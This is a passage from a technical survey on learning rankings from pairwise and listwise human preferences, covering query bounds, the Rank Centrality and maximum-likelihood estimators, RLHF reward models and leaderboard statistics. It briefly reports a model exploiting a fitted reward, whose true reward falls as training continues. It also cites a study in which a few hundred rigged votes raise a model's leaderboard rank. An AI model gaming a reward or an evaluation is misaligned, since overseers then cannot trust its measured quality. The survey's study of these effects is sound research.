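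The upper and lower bounds grow at the same rate, but their constants differ enormously. For n = 100 and ε = δ = 0.05, the total variation algorithm as printed makes more than 100 trillion queries, because its proof requires each item's ratio to its centre to be accurate to within about 0.00007. The lower bound, with its own constant, is about one query. The result settles how the number of queries scales, but the algorithm makes too many for a streaming service to run it.

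### Queries fixed in advance

Without adaptive queries, the number of queries needed grows roughly as n². The lower bound is n² log n/ε². The paper's best algorithm, which meets the multiplicative guarantee, needs on the order of n² log n log(n/ε)/ε³ queries when δ is a fixed power of 1/n.

The coin construction explains the difference. If the pairs are hidden among 100 items, two items chosen at random belong to the same coin with probability 1/99, and any other two have a predictable winner. Larger subsets contain more matching pairs, but the winner again comes from the highest level shown, so they provide almost no tosses for the lower coins. An adaptive algorithm avoids this by first sorting the items to find the pairs.

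The non-adaptive algorithm queries every pair equally often and then runs an adaptive algorithm on the stored answers. This works only if the adaptive algorithm never uses many answers about any one pair, so Chierichetti and colleagues spread each comparison of two centres over all the items in the lower cluster. They compare each of these items with the higher centre by the renewal method, then use the item's known ratio to its own centre to convert the result into a comparison of the two centres.

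The n² bound depends on scores being very unequal. If the ratio between scores is bounded, which is the usual assumption for estimators that use logged data, comparing every item with one arbitrary pivot is enough, and the number of queries again grows as n log n. The adaptive algorithms achieve that growth without any bound on the ratio.

### Dependence on exact IIA

All these algorithms show people only pairs, and the lower bounds apply even to algorithms that use subsets of any size, so larger subsets cannot improve the growth rates. This holds only because, under IIA, the odds between two items are the same in every subset. IIA fails in the example of the car and the two buses, where the algorithm would predict that the car wins a third of the three-way choices instead of half. That is a total variation error of 0.17, which no number of pairwise queries would reveal.

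Pairwise choices also cannot determine the scores for a population of two equally large groups that each follow their own Plackett-Luce model. *Learning a Mixture of Two Multinomial Logits* proves this, and also proves that choices from subsets of two and three items can determine both lists of scores. *Learning an arbitrary mixture of two multinomial logits* (2020) restates the number of queries needed as about 6n. Each query returns the exact choice probabilities of a subset instead of one person's choice, so this number is not comparable with the rates above. For random-utility models in general, Chierichetti and colleagues note that the best known algorithms need exponentially many queries on subsets of roughly √n items.

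## Guarantees for logged human preferences, reward models and leaderboards

Adaptive algorithms choose which items people compare, but most human preference data reach the analyst after someone else has made that choice. For example, a website may have paired language models at random, or a company may have kept annotators' rankings from an earlier project. The analyst cannot request more comparisons of a close pair, so no one can guarantee a tolerance ε before looking at the log. The theory for logged data instead bounds the error of the fitted scores, and the bound depends on which comparisons the log contains.

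### Fitting scores to a log

Maximum likelihood chooses the scores under which the logged responses are most probable. The problem is convex in the log-scores, so a computer can solve it reliably, but a finite solution does not always exist. Fang and colleagues cite a condition that L. R. Ford proved in 1957: however we divide the items into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten an item in the other. If a model has won all its comparisons, the condition fails and the model's fitted score is infinite. A penalty on large log-scores, which works like a prior, keeps every score finite.

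*Rank Centrality* (Negahban, Oh and Shah, 2012) computes the scores from a random walk. Let d be the largest number of opponents that any item has.

1. At item i, pick each of its opponents with probability 1/d. If i has fewer than d opponents, stay at i with the remaining probability.
2. Move to the chosen opponent j with a probability equal to j's win rate against i, and otherwise stay at i.
3. Repeat, and use the long-run share of time spent at each item as its score.

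With exact win probabilities,

θ_i × p_ji = θ_iθ_j/(θ_i + θ_j) = θ_j × p_ij.

If the walk spends time at each item in proportion to its score, it moves from i to j as often as from j to i, so the share of time it spends at each item stays constant.

Both methods account for the strength of opponents, which raw win rates do not. Suppose a log of the running example (A = 1.00, B = 0.90, C = 0.50, D = 0.02, E = 0.01) contains equal numbers of comparisons of A with B, A with C, C with D and C with E. On average, C wins 76% of its comparisons and A only 60%, because C often meets the weak items D and E. Ranking by win rate puts C first however long the log is, while the random walk and maximum likelihood put A first once there is enough data.

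Neither method works well for items that appear only a few times. When the basic random walk was run on results from the 2002 NASCAR season, its top two drivers had each entered only one race. Negahban and colleagues propose adding imaginary wins for both items in each pair, which pulls win rates based on few comparisons towards 1/2.

### The shape of the comparison graph

The comparison graph links two items if people compared them. The graph must be connected to rank all the items from a log, but connected graphs can give estimates of very different accuracy. The table shows four ways to spread 100,000 comparisons over 100 equally good items. The standard errors are normal approximations for the estimated rating gap between two items far apart in the graph, such as the two ends of the chain.

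| Comparisons in the log | Standard error (Elo points) | Fewest crossings per item |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair equally often | 11 | 1,010 |
| Every item with one pivot | 15 | 1,010 |
| Two groups of 50 joined by one pair | 57 | 0.8 |
| A chain, each item with the next | 109 | 20 |

When a single pair joins two groups, every comparison between the groups depends on the 41 times people saw that pair. In the chain, the errors of the 99 links add up.

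Negahban and colleagues prove a bound in which the graph's shape appears explicitly. Suppose people compare each linked pair T times and no score is more than C times another. Then the error of the whole list of scores, relative to its length as a vector, is at most

c × C^(5/2) × (κ/ξ) × √(ln n / (Td)),

with probability at least 1 − 4/n^(c/8), for a constant c of at least 8. Here κ is the largest number of opponents divided by the smallest. The spectral gap ξ measures how fast a walk that picks opponents at random forgets its starting point, and it is close to zero when a few links join large groups.

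The bound shows which properties of a graph matter, but it doesn't give a practical estimate of how many comparisons are needed. For 100 items, C = 10 and a complete graph, the theorem applies only if T is at least about 1.2 million. In simulations with 400 items, the random walk was as accurate as maximum likelihood with 32 comparisons per pair. The theorem also gives no guarantee for a log that compares every item with one pivot, although the table shows that this is a good design. A walk on that graph alternates between the pivot and the other items, so ξ is zero.

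In *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model*, Ruijian Han and Yiming Xu use a different measure of connectivity. For any group of items, they divide the number of comparisons linking it to the rest by the number of items on the smaller side. The last column of the table gives the smallest such ratio, counting repeated comparisons separately. The pivot and complete designs score alike on this measure. The chain scores higher than the two-group design, although it is less accurate, because the measure depends only on the smallest ratio. Han and Xu therefore sum √(ln n/h) over a growing sequence of groups, where h is the ratio for each group. This sum is large for a chain because many successive groups have small ratios.

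If the log-scores and subset sizes stay bounded and the sum tends to zero as n grows, the largest error among the estimated log-scores also tends to zero. The result covers subsets of different sizes and graphs in which some items appear far more often than others. Confidence intervals based on a normal approximation need comparisons to be spread more evenly across items, because errors in the scores of poorly measured opponents affect the estimate for a frequently compared item. These results are asymptotic in n, so unlike a PAC bound they have no δ that a user can set.

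### Recovering a top set from random pairs

*Spectral Method and Regularized MLE Are Both Optimal for Top-K Ranking* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2017) assumes that each pair enters the log at random with the same probability. If items have d opponents on average, a given item has none with probability of about exp(−d). All n items are therefore likely to have an opponent only if d exceeds ln n, which is about five for 100 items.

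Let Δ_ℓ be the difference between the ℓ-th and the next score when the largest is 1. With a bounded score ratio, both the random walk and penalised maximum likelihood find the exact top ℓ items from a total of order

n ln n / Δ_ℓ²

comparisons, with a failure probability of order 1/n⁵. No method can do better by more than a constant factor. The proof bounds the largest error of any single score, because a small average error could still hide one badly wrong score next to the cut.

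This rate multiplies the difficulty of the closest decision by the number of items, because random pairs include items far from the cut as often as items next to it. For 100 nearly equal items, separating one particular pair takes 99 times as many comparisons from a log of random pairs as it would if only that pair were compared. The analyst also doesn't know Δ_ℓ, so they can't use the theorem to confirm that a particular log is large enough.

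### From fixed items to reward models

A reward model must score answers that nobody has compared, so it cannot give each answer a free parameter. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the log-score of answer a to prompt s is linear:

r(s, a) = w · φ(s, a).

The vector φ(s, a) contains d known features of the text, usually the output of a language model without its last layer, and w contains d unknown weights. The theorem assumes that the features and weights have bounded length, that responses follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that the features stay fixed during training. In practice, developers train the features too, which the theorem does not cover.

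For the q-th of Q logged comparisons, let x_q be the difference between the two answers' feature vectors. If ŵ is the maximum-likelihood estimate, (ŵ − w) · x_q is the error in the predicted log-score gap. Zhu and colleagues measure the estimate by the root mean square of this error over the log, and prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

√( (1/Q) × sum over q of ((ŵ − w) · x_q)² ) ≤ c √( (d + ln(1/δ)) / (γ²Q) ).

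This form applies when the logged differences span all directions of the weights that matter; otherwise the bound has an extra term. The number of features d takes the place of the number of items. The factor γ is the smallest value of p(1 − p) that the bounds on features and weights allow, which is about exp(−R) if log-scores can differ by R. (The pairwise theorem sets R to the product of the two length bounds, but the difference between two feature vectors can be twice as long, so R should be twice that product, as in the paper's later theorem for rankings.)

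For evenly matched answers, a normal approximation gives a mean squared error of about 4d/Q in the estimated log-score gap, where d is the number of features and Q is the number of comparisons. With 4,096 features and 100,000 comparisons, the typical error is 0.40, enough to turn a true win probability of 0.50 into a prediction of 0.60.

### Why accurate estimates can lead to bad answers

The error norm averages over the pairs in the log, but a trained language model may choose answers that hardly appear there. Suppose the log compares A with B many thousands of times but compares A with a third answer, F, only once, and that F would lose to A four times in five. F wins its only comparison with probability 0.2. If it does, maximum likelihood gives F the highest reward the bounds allow, and a model that maximises the fitted reward chooses F. The model's expected loss is therefore 0.2 × ln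 4 = 0.28 in log-score, however many more times people compare A with B. The mistake has little effect on the error norm, because an error of 5 in F's log-score adds only 25/Q to the mean square over the Q comparisons.

Zhu and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a problem with four possible answers, where the greedy choice loses at least 0.1 in expected reward for every Q above 1. They propose a pessimistic method, which considers all weights w within the error bound of the estimate and chooses the policy (the rule that picks an answer for each prompt) whose worst expected reward over these weights is highest. In the example, F's worst plausible reward is very low, so the pessimistic policy avoids it.

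The pessimistic policy's loss is at most a constant times the error bound multiplied by a coverage term,

‖ Σ^(−1/2) (φ* − v) ‖,

where Σ is the average of x_q x_qᵀ over the log, φ* is the average feature vector of the best answers, and v is any fixed reference vector. The term is small if the log often compares answers that differ in the direction of φ* − v. If A is the best answer, v can be the features of B, and if a tenth of the log compares A with B, the term is at most √10, or 3.2. The data thus have to cover good answers but not every bad one. Zhu and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same order in d, Q and the coverage term.

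For fixed items, where each feature only identifies an item, Σ is the Laplacian matrix of the comparison graph, so connectivity is a special case of coverage.

Pessimism over all plausible weights is hard to compute for a neural network. Developers of language models instead penalise the trained model for moving away from the model it started from, which keeps it near answers that the data cover. Zhu and colleagues regard their theorem as a rationale for this penalty, but it does not show how strong the penalty should be. The penalty addresses a problem seen in experiments from 2022, which they cite, where the true reward first rose and then fell as training continued against a fitted reward.

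### Longer rankings and better-chosen questions

When annotators rank k answers, developers can fit Plackett-Luce to the whole ranking or break it into k(k − 1)/2 pairs and fit Bradley-Terry. OpenAI used the second method for InstructGPT, an early language model trained on human rankings. Zhu and colleagues prove that both estimates converge. Their error bound for the full Plackett-Luce fit has an extra factor of k². They attribute this factor to a loose proof, since the full fit is more accurate when Q is large.

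Breaking rankings reduces accuracy only slightly. For equally good items, Han and Xu's variance formulas imply that it increases standard errors by 3% for rankings of four, 7% for rankings of ten, and at most about 15% for any length. Calculating those standard errors also takes much less computation. The exact calculation for Plackett-Luce has to consider every order of the k items, so for k = 8 it takes 720 times as long as the calculation for broken rankings. Han and Xu did not use the full fit on their horse-racing data, which had up to 14 horses per race.

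Whether longer rankings reduce the number of queries depends partly on the proof. In Zhu and colleagues' bound for rankings broken into pairs, a ranking of any length counts no more than a single pair. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* uses the independence of comparisons within a Plackett-Luce ranking when the pairs have no answer in common. For even k, a ranking of k answers therefore contains at least k/2 independent comparisons. Katkuri and colleagues point out that Lee, Yi and Oh's guarantee, in which the number of queries falls as 1/k, requires the algorithm to select informative answers. They add that in Lee, Yi and Oh's experiments, breaking rankings into pairs worked better than the Plackett-Luce fit.

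If more data can be collected, the theory also suggests what to ask next. Zhu and colleagues recommend the pair whose feature difference x has the largest xᵀΣ⁻¹x, which is the direction the log covers worst. *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (2024) applies the same idea to subsets, choosing how often to show each one to maximize the determinant of the information matrix. There are too many subsets to examine them all, so its algorithm considers a random sample at each step. For a fixed list of items and an exact top set, Goldberger and Rudi's adaptive algorithm can choose the queries.

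In 2026, Katkuri and colleagues compared rankings of different lengths with pairs by training simulated robot arms on judgements from a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, instead of people. Over five runs per method, no ranking length was consistently better than pairs, and the differences were mostly within the noise. The choice of images in each query had a larger effect. The robot succeeded in 93% of trials when each query showed three images from different stages of a drawer-opening task, compared with 27% when the images were picked at random. This comparison used only three runs per method, but it agrees with the theory's emphasis on coverage.

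### How a public leaderboard computes its ranks

According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site uses Bradley-Terry because the model is well established for pairwise comparisons, quick to compute and easy to extend with more features. The public code in LMArena's *Arena-Rank* includes an example that fits the model to about 140,000 released votes and prints ratings and 95% confidence intervals for the ten highest-rated language models. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, states that the released votes are only a fraction of the total. Research published in January 2025 already used 1.7 million votes on more than 190 models. Outsiders who rank the same models from 140,000 votes get confidence intervals about 3.5 times as wide as those from 1.7 million.

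Arena reports a raw rank and a rank spread for each model. The raw rank is the model's position when all models are sorted by rating, without ties. The rank spread is the range from the best to the worst rank the model could have, given the confidence intervals of all the models.

If 1.7 million votes were spread evenly over 190 similar models, the estimated rating gap between any two would be accurate to within about 7 Elo points with 95% confidence. A 7-point gap corresponds to a win probability of 0.51. For the estimates for all 17,955 pairs to be within the margin simultaneously, the margin would have to be about 17 points. The raw order would be an ε-ranking under the multiplicative criterion for ε = 0.025, with an error probability of 0.05. Real leaderboards are less accurate for new models, which have fewer votes.

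Such accuracy does not determine the order of models with nearly equal scores. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) shows that removing two votes, or 0.003% of the data, changed the top model on an earlier Arena leaderboard from GPT-4-1106-preview to GPT-4-0125-preview. In both votes, GPT-4-0125-preview had lost to a much weaker model. Such losses have a large effect because one vote moves a fitted log-score roughly in proportion to the difference between the actual and predicted results. A loss to an opponent that the model is expected to beat nine times in ten lowers its score almost twice as much as a loss to an equal.

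Even so, removing two such losses from a model with 5,000 evenly matched votes would raise its rating by only about a quarter of an Elo point. The change at the top therefore mostly shows that the two models were practically tied. Either order would be acceptable under the multiplicative criterion, and both models' rank spreads would very probably have included first place.

### Confidence sets for ranks

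A PAC guarantee gives the number of queries to make for a fixed tolerance. A user can instead compute a confidence set for ranks from existing data to see how much of the order the data determine. The set contains the true ranks with probability at least 1 − δ and shows which items might be in the wrong order, whereas an ε-ranking does not identify the pairs it may have swapped.

The simplest way to construct confidence sets for ranks starts with confidence intervals for all the scores. *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (Chandra and Xie, 2025) traces this method to earlier work. Item i's best possible rank is one more than the number of items whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst possible rank is n minus the number of items whose intervals lie entirely below its own. In the running example, A leads B by 18 Elo points and B leads C by 102. If every rating is accurate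 to within 15 points, the intervals of A and B overlap, so each could rank 1 or 2, while C, D and E must rank 3, 4 and 5.

This guarantee requires all the intervals to be correct at once. If each of 190 intervals has 95% confidence on its own, about ten will miss the true value on average. Dividing the error probability equally among the intervals makes them jointly valid but widens each by 86%. Later methods get narrower sets by testing the differences between scores directly, since two scores can differ significantly even when their separate intervals overlap.

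Chandra and Xie explain that a rank is discrete, so the central limit theorem does not apply to it and the ordinary bootstrap fails. If 100 items are almost equally good, one of them still gets the highest fitted score by luck. The bootstrap simulates new data from the fitted scores or resamples the log, so that lucky lead carries over into the new data and the item stays near the top in most repetitions.

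Chandra and Xie's alternative simulates only the noise. Under Plackett-Luce, the data are a known function of the scores and of random noise with a known distribution. If we knew the actual noise, we could work back from the data to the scores. Chandra and Xie draw many artificial copies of the noise, work back from the observed data with each, and collect the resulting rankings as candidates for the confidence set. To reduce computation, they limit how many pairs a candidate may order differently from the data. They prove coverage for finite samples, even when the true scores are very close. The method does not protect against dishonest votes or a wrong model of how people choose.

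### Independent responses

All these guarantees assume that responses are independent. On a public website, one visitor may cast many votes, which are correlated because they reflect the same tastes. If visitors cast 20 votes each and the correlation between two votes by the same person is 0.05, the variance of a win rate is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times what it would be with independent votes. The fitted scores still converge, but the intervals should be about 40% wider. Resampling whole visitors instead of single votes corrects the intervals, provided the log identifies visitors.

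Votes can also be dependent because someone coordinates them. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) added simulated votes to 1.7 million real ones and found that a few hundred dishonest votes could improve a model's rank. Wider intervals do not correct this, because the dishonest votes all err in the same direction. A site has to detect and remove those votes, and it can report how few votes would change each rank.

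### Fixed scores

Over time, developers update models and visitors ask different questions. If a model improves while the log is growing, its fitted score lies between the old and new values, depending on how many votes each version received. When analysts know about an update, they can avoid this by treating each version as a separate item. For gradual change, they can let each log-score vary smoothly over time, though this leaves fewer votes for estimating each period's scores.

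Scores may also depend on how the site presents an answer. Fang and colleagues describe an extension in which the log-odds of i over j are

ln θ_i − ln θ_j + v · (x_i − x_j),

where x_i contains features of this particular showing, such as the answer's length or its position on the screen, and v contains their estimated effects. Arena uses such an extension to adjust for style. The effects can be estimated only if the features vary from one comparison to the next. If each model always wrote answers of the same length, no amount of data could separate the effect of length from the model's own score. The adjusted ranking also answers a different question, namely which model people would prefer if the answers had the same style.

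### One population

If groups of voters have different tastes, the fitted scores depend on the mix of people who voted, and a different mix can produce a different order. The simplest fix is a separate leaderboard for each known group or type of question. Hidden groups are harder to recover from pairwise choices, although Fang and colleagues cite a 2022 proof that, with two groups and at least five items, the win probabilities of all pairs determine both groups' scores except in special cases.

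### Comparisons selected by their outcome

Fang and colleagues note that the usual analysis assumes that the choice of items to compare does not depend on their scores. A site that pairs models according to earlier logged votes breaks this assumption. The likelihood stays the same because the pairing rule uses only information already in the log, but theorems that assume random pairs no longer apply, and the usual confidence intervals may be inaccurate.

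Selection on information outside the log is more harmful. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.526, but people who prefer A vote 80% of the time and people who prefer B vote 90% of the time. A then wins only 49.7% of the recorded votes, and more data make the wrong order look more certain. Recording skipped comparisons at least shows how large the bias could be, and weighting the votes corrects it if the response rate for each preference is known.

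Developers can also bias a published rating by choosing which version to publish based on test results. If a developer privately tests ten equally good versions with 3,000 votes each and publishes the one with the highest rating, that rating is about 10 Elo points too high on average. Chandra and Xie mention intervals that account for the winner being chosen for its high estimate. A leaderboard can avoid the bias more simply by using only votes collected after the developer chooses.
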